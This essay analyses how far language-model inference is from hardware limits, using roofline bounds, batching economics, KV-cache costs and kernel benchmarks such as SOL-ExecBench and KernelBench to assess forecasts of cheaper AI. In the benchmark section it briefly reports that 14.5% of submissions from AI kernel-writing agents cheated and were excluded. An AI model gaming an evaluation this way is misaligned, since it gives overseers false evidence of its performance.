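# How far AI inference is from optimal, and what that implies for forecasts of cost and capability

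## How a language model is run and what an answer costs

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. A language model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is trained once, over weeks or months, and then answers requests for as long as its owner keeps it in service. Each answer uses time on expensive chips. By most measures, the price of a given level of performance has fallen several-fold a year, but much of the software that runs these models is still slower than the chips allow. AI systems now write faster versions of that software.

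These facts are the starting point for an argument that present systems are far from optimal, that engineers or AI systems can close the gap, that closing it would make capability much cheaper, and that forecasts of AI progress should change accordingly. Whether the argument works depends a good deal on how a data centre produces an answer and who pays for each part of the process.

### From prompt to answer

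A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. To run it, a computer turns the tokens into lists of numbers, multiplies these by the weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An answer of a thousand tokens usually takes about a thousand passes through the model.

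Attention is the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes each new one. In each layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which it uses again when processing later tokens. These vectors do not change as the text grows, so the server computes them once and stores them in the KV cache instead of processing the whole text again on every pass.

A request goes through two phases, prefill and decode, as DigitalOcean's *The Hidden Bottlenecks in LLM Inference and How to Fix Them* (2026) describes. The server first splits the text into tokens. In prefill, it runs the entire prompt through the model at once, which fills the cache and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one per pass, running only the newest token through the weights and using the cache for the earlier ones, while it streams the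 words to the user.

The cache can be very large. LLaMA 2-13B, an older open model with 13 billion weights, needs 6.7 gigabytes of it for a single conversation of 8,192 tokens, by the arithmetic in How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook. The weights take 26 gigabytes, so four such conversations outweigh the model. Newer designs compress the cache. For Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, the research group Epoch AI puts it at about 280 megabytes for a conversation of similar length, in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*

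### Arithmetic and memory

A chip's speed at running a model depends on how many arithmetic operations it can do per second and how many bytes per second it can fetch from its main memory, where the weights and caches are stored. Nvidia's H100, a widely rented GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI), can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes. That is about 295 operations per byte, according to Baseten's *Calculating Inference Bottlenecks*. If a computation needs fewer operations per byte than this, fetching the data takes longer than the arithmetic and sets the minimum time for the job; if it needs more, the arithmetic sets the minimum. This minimum time is called the speed-of-light bound.

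Prefill is limited by arithmetic, because the chip can use each weight it reads for every token of the prompt, and prompts often run to thousands of tokens. Decode for a single user is limited by memory reads. The chip fetches two bytes for each 16-bit weight and does only one multiplication and one addition with it. That is one operation per byte on a chip that could do 295, so it uses about a third of one percent of its arithmetic capacity. It has to read the weights again for every token because its fast on-chip memory holds megabytes and the weights take up many gigabytes.

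The programs that do this work on the chip are called kernels. Each performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, or several fused together. *PackInfer* (2026) describes how an attention kernel splits the work into blocks, assigns them to the chip's many small processors, and moves data between main memory and on-chip memory. Two kernels can compute the same thing at very different speeds. Flash Attention, a famous example, saves time by never writing a large intermediate table to main memory or reading it back. Uneven work also slows a kernel. In one profile in *PackInfer*, the busiest processor was active for about 36 times as many cycles as the least busy, because the requests differed so much in length.

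### Sharing the weights

A server reduces the waste in decode by serving many people together. It takes the newest token from each of several hundred conversations and runs them all through the model in one batch, so one read of the weights produces a token for each conversation. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that cost per token can be a thousand times higher without batching. He divides the cost of renting the chips for one step by the number of tokens the step produces, which equals the number of conversations in the batch. With continuous batching, users need not start or finish together, because the server gives a free slot to the next waiting request at the following step.

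Epoch AI modeled Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. At four bits per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes, which the rack can ideally read in about 0.87 milliseconds. A 1,000-token answer therefore requires about 870 milliseconds of reading weights, whether the rack is serving 200 users or 800. Each user adds about half a millisecond for reading their cache over the whole answer, and about one millisecond of arithmetic to prefill an 8,000-token prompt. The rack can do one user's prefill arithmetic while it reads weights for another's decode. At around 870 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and beyond that a bigger batch only makes everyone wait longer. With 25,000-token prompts, this happens at about 130 users.

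The weights belong to everyone in the batch, but each conversation has a cache of its own, and reading the caches can swallow most of the gain. How To Scale Your Model gives the theoretical best for LLaMA 2-13B on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of cache per user:

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Total with a cache one fifth the size |
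|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 201 | 240 |
| 8 | 82 | 659 | 1,429 |
| 64 | 14 | 923 | 3,757 |
| 240 | 4 | 964 | 4,529 |

With the full cache, going from 8 users to 240 would raise total output by less than half and make each user's answer about twenty times slower. The 240-user case is hypothetical because the chips run out of memory soon after 16 users. Much of the saving from better model design comes from shrinking this cache.

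Quantisation also reduces the work by storing weights, and often the cache, in fewer bits. At 16 bits, Kimi K2.6 would fill 2,000 gigabytes, and each read would take four times as long. Quantisation can reduce quality, but Kiely (2026) writes in *The efficient frontier of LLM inference* that large gains are possible with little or no loss, especially with recent number formats.

A mixture-of-experts model keeps many of its weights in separate blocks called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek V3 has about 700 billion weights and uses about 37 billion for any one token. This reduces arithmetic more than it reduces the reading of weights from memory, because the tokens in a large batch go to different experts and together use nearly all of them. Such models therefore need bigger batches. The rule of thumb Pope gave Patel is 300 conversations multiplied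 by the ratio of total to active weights, or about 2,400 if one expert in eight is active. Operators often use batches two or three times that size.

Providers also use batch size to choose between cheap tokens and fast ones. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) works out this trade-off for several popular models. SemiAnalysis' benchmarks of the model DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's B300 chip (*DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*) put the cost at $0.08 per million tokens when each user receives 95 tokens a second, $0.37 at 167 and $0.65 at 240. Users therefore get 2.5 times the speed at about eight times the cost. Patel mentions a similar trade-off in commercial "fast modes", with coding assistants that charge six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. A figure for cost per token is therefore hard to interpret without the speed.

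### The cost of a task

Three factors multiply to give the cost of getting something done:

cost per task = tokens per task × chip-seconds per token × price per chip-second

The chip-seconds have to include the time a chip sits idle, because someone pays for that too. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second, each chip-second costs $0.00083. A million tokens take 1,000 chip-seconds and cost about $0.83, so a task of 20,000 tokens costs 1.7 cents. Three dollars is a reasonable round figure for an H100. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports median H100 prices in November 2026 of $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 reserved.

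A faster kernel and a smaller model of equal skill both lower the chip-seconds per token, without changing the price of renting a chip. The smaller model does so because it has fewer weights to fetch and multiply. If a faster kernel doubled the output of the whole service, which requires much more than doubling the speed of one operation, the 1.7 cents would fall to 0.8.

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which raises the number of tokens per task. These tokens take up chip time like any others. At five times the length, the same task costs 8.3 cents, and probably somewhat more, because a longer text also means a bigger cache to read at each step. Whether the extra tokens are worth it depends on the task. In the translation experiments of *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), thinking raised the cost of inference substantially, and the quality score was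 about one percentage point lower. On a hard mathematical problem, a model may need the extra tokens to reach an answer at all. If a service becomes twice as fast but its model writes twice as much, the cost per task stays the same.

Prompt tokens and answer tokens take different amounts of chip time, so strictly the identity should be applied separately to prefill and decode and the two results added. Pope told Patel that providers have typically charged three to five times as much per output token as per input token, which he takes as a sign that memory bandwidth limits decode. The prompt can still be most of the bill. Epoch AI cites an average request of about 6,000 tokens in and 800 out. Even at a ratio of five to one, the prompt makes up 60% of the bill for such a request, before any discount for text that the server already has in its cache.

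### Cost and price

Everything so far concerns what it costs the provider to produce a token. The customer sees a price, and the two can move apart.

The cost per token also depends on whether a firm owns its chips or rents them. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 costs $2.26 an hour for a very large company that owns its chips. In Sarı's index, the median on-demand rental price for the same chip is $9.32 an hour. With the same model and software, the firm that rents pays about four times as much per token.

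In the conversation with Patel, Pope says that competition pushes prices close to cost, since a rival could undercut a higher price. This is plausible for open models, which anyone with chips can serve, but less so for a model that only one company has. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of 50% on its GPT models, keeping half the price after paying to serve them, and that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K2.6, charges close to cost.

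The guess about Moonshot is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own throughput estimate. After calibration against benchmark runs, that estimate is about 400,000 output tokens a second for the rack of 72 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, a million output tokens would cost $0.15, including prefill. At the $7.99 per chip-hour that Sarı reports for the comparable B200, they would cost $0.40. Moonshot charges $4.00. Part of the gap is probably real cost that the estimate leaves out, such as half-empty racks, longer conversations, older chips and users who want faster output. Part of it may be margin. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributes, so a provider's price is weak evidence of how efficiently it runs its chips.

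Company accounts help only a little. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. That was 58% of its revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. The research firm Sacra points out that this includes spending beyond serving customers, so the remaining 42% is not a gross margin. Most of the revenue comes from charging per token, but a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and what a subscriber pays per token depends on how much that subscriber uses. Anthropic blamed the increase from 48% to 58% mainly on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. In the terms of the identity, this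 is a rise in the price per chip-second, which can happen even while the software gets faster.

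## What "far from optimal" can mean

The case for expecting much cheaper AI, and for changing forecasts because of it, has four premises:

1. Current AI systems run far from optimally.
2. Engineers, or AI systems, can close the gap.
3. Closing it makes a given level of capability much cheaper.
4. Cheaper capability should change forecasts of AI progress.

Dan Fu, who leads the kernels team at the cloud company Together AI, makes a similar argument. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) reports his view that large training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that inference often uses less than 10%. Fu concludes that today's systems are nowhere near their limits and that better software could bring another order of magnitude of improvement. He therefore doubts that hardware limits are about to stall progress towards artificial general intelligence. The engineer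 Pete Warden starts from similar figures in *I Know We’re in an AI Bubble Because Nobody Wants Me 😭* (2025) and concludes that a company spending billions of dollars a month on GPUs ought to spend a few hundred million a year on making its software faster.

Both rely on the first premise, which is less clear than it looks because "optimal" has at least four meanings, depending on what one holds fixed.

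### Four optima

Suppose the model, the chip, the requests and even the list of multiplications are fixed. Then only the code can improve, and the optimum is the fastest kernel that could do those multiplications on that chip. The chip's specifications give a lower bound on the running time, so anyone can estimate how far a kernel is from this optimum.

An operator with a fixed model and fixed chips can still decide how many requests to serve together, when to do prefill, and how to keep the racks busy. The optimum is then the best-run service. Epoch AI estimated 640,000 output tokens a second for a rack serving Kimi K2.6, then lowered the figure to 400,000 after calibrating it against benchmark runs. By these estimates, the ideal output is 1.6 times that of a benchmarked service, and a commercial service with quiet hours presumably falls further short. The ideal also depends on how long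 users will wait, so SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives a curve of total output against speed per user rather than a single speed for the chip.

When only the capability is held fixed, the model can change too, and the optimum is the model that achieves that capability with the least computation. That might be a smaller model, or one that reaches the answer in fewer tokens. No formula gives the least computation a task requires, so estimates of how far inference is from this optimum are mostly guesses, even where the past rate of improvement can be measured.

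Finally, if the chips can change too, the only limits left are physical. The researcher Tim Dettmers's essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* is introduced on his site as a look at "the physical reality of computation." He debated Fu on a podcast in January 2026, *The End of GPU Scaling?* They may disagree partly because they use different optima. Chips could be close to what physics allows while the software on them leaves most of their performance unused.

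The distinction matters most for the largest estimates, such as Trask's in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*. Trask reasons that if a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the computation, the old one was "roughly 90% waste". He then estimates the remaining waste, using GPT-3-era models as his baseline. Using only the relevant part of a model might save a factor of 4,000 to 39 million, and removing redundant weights might save another factor of 10 to 40. Ending most retraining would cut spending to two-sevenths, a factor of 3.5. Multiplying these gives a total saving of between 140,000 and 5.5 billion times.

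Trask bases the biggest factor on an analogy with the number of books in a library section and pages in a book, which he calls crude. The factors probably overlap too, since a model without redundant weights has fewer irrelevant ones to skip. If the total were right, it would still mostly measure the distance to a model that nobody has built yet. Even if an engineer had run GPT-3 as fast as its chips allowed, Trask would count most of the computation as waste. Removing that waste takes research discoveries. Evidence that engineers (or AI systems) are good at removing waste from a kernel, where the target is known, doesn't tell us much about how soon those discoveries will come.

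### The roofline

The speed-of-light bound for a kernel follows from the chip's peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth. The arithmetic takes at least operations / peak rate, and moving the data takes at least bytes moved / bandwidth. A chip can fetch the next block of data while it works on the last one, so in the best case the shorter job hides entirely behind the longer:

time = max(operations / peak rate, bytes moved / bandwidth)

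With no overlap, the time would be the sum of the two terms, which is at most twice the larger one. Epoch AI uses the same formula for a whole service, partly because one term is often so much larger that the sum and the maximum are nearly equal.

The arithmetic intensity of a computation is the number of operations divided by the bytes moved. The two terms are equal when this intensity equals the peak rate divided by the bandwidth, a value called the ridge point. Computations with lower intensity are memory-bound, and those with higher intensity are arithmetic-bound. The name "roofline" comes from the shape of the graph in *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008), where attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak and then stays flat.

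One of the chips in that paper, an AMD Opteron with two cores, had a ridge point of about 1 operation per byte. Its successor had the same memory bandwidth but slightly more than four times the arithmetic rate, which raised the ridge point to 4.4. The H100's is about 295. This comparison is loose because the Opteron figures are for 64-bit numbers and the H100's for 16-bit ones, but arithmetic rates have clearly grown faster than memory bandwidth. As a result, memory bandwidth now limits more computations, and these leave much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle no matter how good the kernel is.

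A real kernel may be unable to reach the bound, and some of the apparent gap depends on which peaks go into the formula. Williams and colleagues measured the bandwidth that their machines could sustain. On the newer Opteron, a standard test reached 16.6 gigabytes a second, against a theoretical peak of 21.2. Using the theoretical peak would lower the calculated minimum time and make the same memory-bound kernel look further from optimal. Modern chips also slow down when they reach their power or heat limits. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this problem by locking the chip's clock frequency and calculating the bound for that frequency.

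### How SOLAR counts the bytes

The number of bytes moved is harder to determine than the number of operations, because it depends on how much data a kernel can keep on the chip. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from NVIDIA that calculates the bound directly from a model's source code. A language model first rewrites the program as simple loops. The tool runs these loops and compares their output with the original's, and the language model corrects any mismatch. A conventional program then calculates the operations and bytes from the dimensions of the tables involved. The check can miss a bad translation if the test inputs don't expose it. Still, this method is better than asking a language model for the bound outright, which gave the right answer for only 38% of the test problems built from sections of models.

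SOLAR produces three bounds, all with the same operations but with different assumptions about memory:

- The unfused bound treats each operation separately. Each one reads its inputs from main memory and writes its result back.
- The fused bound lets neighbouring operations pass results to each other on the chip, so intermediate results never go to main memory.
- The cache-aware bound also takes account of the limited size of on-chip memory. When the data don't fit, the kernel has to work through them in tiles and read some of them more than once.

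Huang and colleagues illustrate the first two with a small two-layer program. It takes 256 rows of 256 numbers, turns each row into 512 numbers, and then turns those into 64. That requires 41.9 million multiplications, each with an addition, or 83.9 million operations. At four bytes per number, the inputs, weights and final outputs come to 0.99 megabytes. The intermediate table, 256 rows of 512 numbers, takes up another 0.52 megabytes. An unfused program writes this table to memory and reads it back, so it moves 2.03 megabytes in total.

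On one version of the H100, the bound is 1.00 microseconds without fusion and 0.82 with it. Fusion halves the memory traffic but lowers the bound by only 18%, because arithmetic then becomes the limit. The published times imply that the limit switches from memory to arithmetic at about 50 operations per byte, the ridge point. The unfused program does 41 operations per byte and the fused one does 85.

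The choice of bound can change the answer substantially. On a set of single operations in the KernelBench benchmark, standard software took on average 4.3 times as long as the fused bound, but only 1.9 times as long as the cache-aware bound. The first figure overstates the headroom. It includes a lot of time that no kernel could save, because the data don't fit on the chip.

All three bounds also take the algorithm as given, and a different algorithm can have a lower bound. One step in DeepSeek's attention mechanism multiplies a chain of four tables. This can be done in five orders, all with the same result, but the worst order takes 22 times as many operations as the best. Working from left to right takes about twice as many as the best. SOLAR also calculates its bound from the dimensions of the tables alone, so it misses savings from data that repeat or compress well. A program that beats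 a correct speed-of-light bound has therefore done a different computation, which may be legitimate.

### A large model on a nearly idle chip

The B200, a successor to the H100, is a good test case, but its published specifications differ. SemiAnalysis gives it 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 180 gigabytes of usable memory and 4.5 petaFLOP/s (4,500 trillion operations per second) on 8-bit numbers. For a machine with eight B200s, NVIDIA (2026) lists both 72 and 36 petaFLOP/s, or 9 and 4.5 per chip. A separate NVIDIA summary notes that the larger figure is "with sparsity", meaning that half the weights are zeros in a pattern the chip can skip. The smaller figure applies to ordinary models. The bandwidth is uncertain by a few percent, since NVIDIA's product page lists 64 terabytes per second for the eight chips and the summary lists "up to 62".

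A dense model uses all of its parameters, or weights, for every token. If it has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes to write one token for one user, which takes 8.75 milliseconds at 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic, 140 billion operations, takes only 0.03 milliseconds. The speed-of-light bound is therefore 8.75 milliseconds per token, or 114 tokens a second. No kernel for this computation could be faster than that, but one that reached the bound would use only about 0.4% of the chip's peak arithmetic.

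More users can share each read of the weights. The ridge point of the B200 is about 560 operations per byte, and each request does two operations with each one-byte weight, so about 280 requests can share the read before arithmetic becomes the limit. Ignoring the KV cache, and at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, perfect kernels would give these results:

| Requests in the batch | Least time per step | Peak arithmetic used | Tokens per second, total | Cost per million tokens |
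|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 ms | 0.4% | 114 | $7.29 |
| 28 | 8.75 ms | 10% | 3,200 | $0.26 |
| 280 | 8.75 ms | nearly 100% | 32,000 | $0.026 |
| 560 | 17.4 ms | 100% | 32,100 | $0.026 |

The kernel is optimal in every row, but the cost per token differs by a factor of 280. All of that difference comes from how the operator runs the service and whether there are enough users to fill a batch.

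Reading the cache reduces how much of the chip's arithmetic capacity a service can use. In the 31 microseconds that one request's arithmetic takes, the chip can read about 250 megabytes. If each conversation's cache is larger than that, every extra request adds more reading time than arithmetic time, and arithmetic never becomes the limit, however large the batch. This leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which would shift the balance somewhat. Even the compressed cache of Kimi K2.6 is larger than this, at 278 megabytes for about 8,500 tokens. With caches of that size, the 110 gigabytes left over beside the weights would hold about 395 conversations. Each step would then take 22.5 milliseconds to read the entire 180 gigabytes of memory, but only 12.3 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Even a flawless decode service with its memory full would therefore use only 55% of the chip's arithmetic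 capacity.

Operators can get around these limits by changing the computation. Storing the weights in four bits would halve the 8.75 milliseconds. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Each correct prediction saves a full read of the weights, so a lone user could receive more than 114 tokens a second. According to Epoch AI, the best implementations roughly triple decode output at a given batch size, but multiply the output of the whole service by only 1.6 to 2, because prefill doesn't benefit. The method uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so the gain disappears once arithmetic is the limit.

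### What low utilisation shows

Low use of a chip's arithmetic is therefore poor evidence that its kernels are slow. In the table, even perfect kernels give single-digit utilisation when fewer than 28 requests share the weights. Fu's figure for inference could come from bad kernels, small batches, or long conversations with large caches, and the percentage alone can't distinguish them. The figure does suggest that a better-run service could use idle arithmetic through bigger batches, speculative decoding, or prefill done during decode. Whether an operator can do so depends on having enough requests and on users accepting the resulting speed.

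His figure for training is probably stronger evidence. Training runs many tokens through the weights at once, as prefill does, so its large matrix multiplications should be limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. If a training run gets only 20% of peak, it is losing time, though possibly to communication between chips rather than to the kernels.

Warden similarly says that utilisation is low in interactive applications because batches are small and memory-bound decoding dominates. This explains the low percentage even if the kernels have no faults. His observation that skilled engineers have beaten NVIDIA's own libraries on NVIDIA's chips is better evidence that the software is slow.

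Some utilisation figures have even less to do with kernels. Chip on My Shoulder's *The Utilization Gap* cites a survey by the company Cast AI that found average GPU utilisation of 5% across tens of thousands of computing clusters. It concludes that the industry is wasting 95% of its GPUs. An average over clusters can include many hours when a chip has no work. If the figure measures the share of time that chips are busy, faster kernels would lower it, because the same work would finish sooner. The waste may be real and expensive, but the remedy would be better scheduling or fewer chips.

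High utilisation can also be misleading. A program that multiplied DeepSeek's four tables in the worst order might keep the arithmetic units very busy doing mostly unnecessary work.

A better measure of a kernel is its headroom, the time it takes divided by its speed-of-light bound. Suppose the B200 in the example took 29 milliseconds per token for its single user. It would be using 30% of its memory bandwidth, about the efficiency that Epoch AI inferred from the benchmark runs, although that estimate also includes time spent on communication between chips. The headroom would be 3.3, which is well worth an engineer's time to reduce. Arithmetic utilisation would barely show the problem, because it would be 0.1% when even a perfect kernel gets only 0.4%.

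Speedups over older software have a related weakness. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's model Fable wrote a megakernel, a single kernel that does all the work for a token, and that it ran 18.71 times as fast as an optimised version in PyTorch, the standard library for AI programs. Clark reads this as a hint that AI could automate more of AI research. It may be a good hint, but the speedup depends on how slow the PyTorch version was, and it doesn't show how much faster a kernel could run. Across the 235 problems in Lin and colleagues' benchmark, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with the remaining distance from the bound (r = 0.10). A kernel can be ten times as fast as the PyTorch version and still take more than ten times the minimum time set by the bound.

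## How far current kernels are from the limits of the chip

Published figures for headroom range from about 1.1x to more than 50x. Much of the spread comes from what people chose to time. A ratio for PyTorch in its slowest mode is a poor guide to the headroom in a service whose engineers have spent years optimizing their kernels, so each figure below is listed with the software that was timed.

### A benchmark scored against the bound

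The largest collection of measurements is SOL-ExecBench, which NVIDIA released in March 2026. Lin and colleagues used a language model to extract 7,400 pieces of computation from the code of 124 AI models, then selected 235 as problems. Of these, 94 are single operations, 82 are blocks of several operations, 33 use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and 26 come from an earlier collection recorded in real inference software. Most problems have 16 versions with different input sizes. The benchmark times each submitted kernel on a B200 and checks its output.

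Some of the problems fall outside language-model inference. About a third come from image, audio, video and mixed models, and a fifth are backward passes, which are used only in training.

The score compares three times: the kernel's (K), a baseline program's (B) and the speed-of-light limit (L).

score = (B − L) / ((K − L) + (B − L))

A kernel scores 0.5 if it only matches the baseline, 1 if it reaches the bound, and close to 0 if it is very slow. NVIDIA's own AI agents, which could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, achieved a median score of 0.732 when the baseline was the plain PyTorch program that defines each problem. That median excludes the 14.5% of submissions that cheated.

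It would be easy to read 0.732 as "73% of the way to the limit", but that is slightly too generous. Rearranging the formula gives (K − L) / (B − L) = 1/score − 1, which is 0.37 here. The median kernel therefore still had 37% of the reference program's excess time, and the agents had removed 63%. How much running time that leaves to save depends on how slow the reference was:

| Reference program's time, as a multiple of the bound | Time of a kernel scoring 0.732, as a multiple of the bound | Share of the kernel's time left to save |
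|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 27% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 59% |
| 20 | 8.0 | 87% |

The bottom row is probably closest to the typical problem. Huang and colleagues ran SOLAR on all 3,957 versions of the problems and compared the bound with what they call the best achieved running time. The geometric mean of the ratio was 11.0 for single operations, 10.2 for blocks, 18.8 for the recorded inference operations and 35.8 for the low-precision problems. (A geometric mean multiplies n ratios together and takes the nth root, so a single enormous ratio distorts it less than it would an ordinary average.)

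### Whose best kernel?

These ratios probably measure how far the PyTorch solutions written by NVIDIA's agents are from the chip's limit, rather than how far the state of the art is, as "best achieved" suggests. If a single-operation kernel with the median score of 0.688 takes 11 times the bound, then by the formula the reference program takes about 23 times the bound, so the agents' solution must be 2.1 times as fast as the reference. That is close to the median speedup of 2.0 that Lin and colleagues report for that category.

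The public leaderboard shows nearly the same ratios that Huang and colleagues found. Its baseline is an optimised PyTorch program, apparently the agents' own solutions. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as this baseline on single operations and blocks, and about 38 times as fast on the low-precision problems.

Much faster kernels now exist. CompoundingKernel, an AI system built at Amazon, led three of the leaderboards on 11 November 2026. Dividing the bound's advantage over the baseline by the system's own speedup gives a rough estimate of what is left:

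| Category | Perfect kernel's speedup over the baseline | CompoundingKernel's speedup over the baseline | Remaining headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | about 10× | 4.0× | about 2.5× |
| Blocks of operations | about 10× | 3.6× | about 2.8× |
| Low precision | about 38× | 9.2× | about 4.1× |

The last column is imprecise because the figures in the second column are rounded. The best known kernels are also somewhat closer to the limit than the table shows, since CompoundingKernel held first place on only 89 of the 209 problems. Still, the factor of 10 to 36 no longer describes the best kernels. It still reasonably describes PyTorch code that someone has tried to speed up but has not replaced with custom kernels.

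### Headroom measured from PyTorch

The largest figures come from KernelBench, an older benchmark that Huang and colleagues analysed on an H100. They timed PyTorch in its default eager mode, which runs each operation as it reaches it and usually sends every intermediate result through main memory, and in compiled mode, which first looks for operations to fuse. The ratios below are geometric means relative to the fused bound.

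| KernelBench problems | Eager PyTorch | Compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations (100) | 4.3× | 3.7× |
| Short sequences of operations (100) | 21.6× | 14.3× |
| Older whole architectures (50) | 54.6× | 47.7× |
| Full models (20) | 10.2× | 4.8× |

None of these figures measures how far an expert kernel is from the limit. The 54.6 needs particular care because its group includes ResNet and VGG, image classifiers from the 2010s, and the early language model BERT. Most of the ratio also comes from the assumption about fusion. When Huang and colleagues analysed the operations one at a time, the headroom fell by a factor of 7.8, to about 7. Fusion on that scale is physically possible, so the larger number isn't wrong, but reaching it would mean rewriting much of each network as one program.

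The last row is more relevant to anyone running a current model. Turning on the compiler takes one line of code and cuts the ratio by about half.

In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) selected 59 of the KernelBench problems that matter most for language models, leaving out pooling and the older image and recurrent networks. Agents built on GPT-5 and guided by estimates of the remaining headroom made these 2.07 times as fast as PyTorch. Although this is a lower bound on the headroom, because GPT-5 is now an old model and the agents had a limited number of attempts, it is far below 54.6.

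### What production services run

Companies rarely use eager PyTorch to serve large models to customers. They use serving programs such as vLLM or SGLang, which come with kernels that specialists have already tuned. Qu and colleagues therefore expect smaller gains when they put their own kernels into a serving program.

Benchmarks also weight every problem equally, although some operations take far more GPU time than others in production. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced inference at Alibaba on clusters with more than 10,000 chips. Of the 30 operations they kept, five accounted for about 64% of GPU time: one attention operation (36% by itself), two kinds of mixture-of-experts layer, an 8-bit matrix multiplication, and a separate attention operation for decode. A rarely used image-processing step can move SOL-ExecBench's average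 as much as attention does, but it would have a negligible effect on Alibaba's costs.

Yang and colleagues also tested some of the deployed kernels on one of Alibaba's chips, a non-NVIDIA accelerator that they don't name. Their published ratios imply the following headroom for three operations:

- A general attention kernel took about 2.8 times the bound, on one very long sequence.
- An update step in a newer kind of attention, which keeps a running summary instead of a growing cache, took about 40 times the bound.
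- A decode step over a compressed cache took about 300 times the bound.

The figure of 300 overstates how much faster a separate kernel for this step could be. The current kernel takes only about 19 microseconds, and its bound is roughly 0.06 microseconds because there is so little data to read and so little arithmetic to do. Starting a kernel on a GPU usually takes a few microseconds, so no separate kernel could come close to that bound. The best result Yang and colleagues got from an AI agent was 1.27 times as fast as the deployed kernel.

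A few such cases can noticeably raise an average. If a tenth of the problems in a benchmark have a ratio of 300 instead of 3, the geometric mean rises by 58%. Launch time may explain why Huang and colleagues found 85.9 times the bound for a small network that reads handwritten digits and only 1.1 for a common normalisation step. A service that runs thousands of tiny kernels per token can lose a lot of time to launches. Combining kernels, as a megakernel does, reduces that loss. The possible saving depends on how many launches the service can avoid, which can hardly be estimated from the ratio for one tiny kernel.

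### How much of the gap is reachable

Real kernels can't quite achieve the perfect overlap of fetching and arithmetic that the bound assumes. The arithmetic units sit idle until the first block of data arrives, and some of the chip's processors finish before others. Imperfect overlap can at most double the time, so it can explain a ratio of 1.3 but not one of 10.

Limited on-chip memory matters more. The cache-aware bound cuts the headroom of KernelBench's single operations from 4.3 to 1.9, and that of the short sequences from 21.6 to 10.5. Lin and colleagues give the simpler fused formula as the basis of SOL-ExecBench's bounds, which would make those bounds optimistic in the same way, although their tool can also account for cache size. If the correction for SOL-ExecBench were as large as for KernelBench's single operations, the remaining factor of 2.5 would fall to about 1.1, and today's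 best kernels would be nearly optimal. That is probably too strong a conclusion, since the B200 is a different chip and the input sizes differ. Still, 2.5 looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate.

Leaderboard kernels can also be specialised, because contestants know the input sizes in advance. CompoundingKernel's kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and some contain separate code for different input sizes. A kernel in a serving program has to handle whatever customers send. The program can include specialised versions for the most common sizes, but someone has to write, test and maintain them, so part of the headroom on the leaderboard would take a lot of engineering work to achieve in production.

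### Where experts have already worked

Large matrix multiplications are the best-tuned operations in AI, because nearly every model spends much of its time on them. In *KernelArc*, Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a detailed human-written guide and eight hours to write a kernel that multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an H100. The kernel reached 766 trillion operations a second, or 77% of the chip's peak of 989 trillion. NVIDIA's library, cuBLAS, reached about 742 trillion, or 75%.

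The multiplication takes 137 billion operations, so the lower bound is 139 microseconds. The agent's kernel took 179 microseconds and the library's took 185. A perfect kernel would therefore cut the library's time by a quarter, though some of that saving may be impossible if the chip slows down at its power limit.

SOL-ExecBench has a similar problem, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, from the output step of attention. In August 2026, KernelArc led this problem's leaderboard with a score of just 0.546, which means it had removed 17% of the baseline's excess time. In November, CompoundingKernel was 4% slower than the baseline on this problem, though it was 4 times as fast on the average single operation. The baseline probably calls NVIDIA's library here, and there isn't much left to gain over that library.

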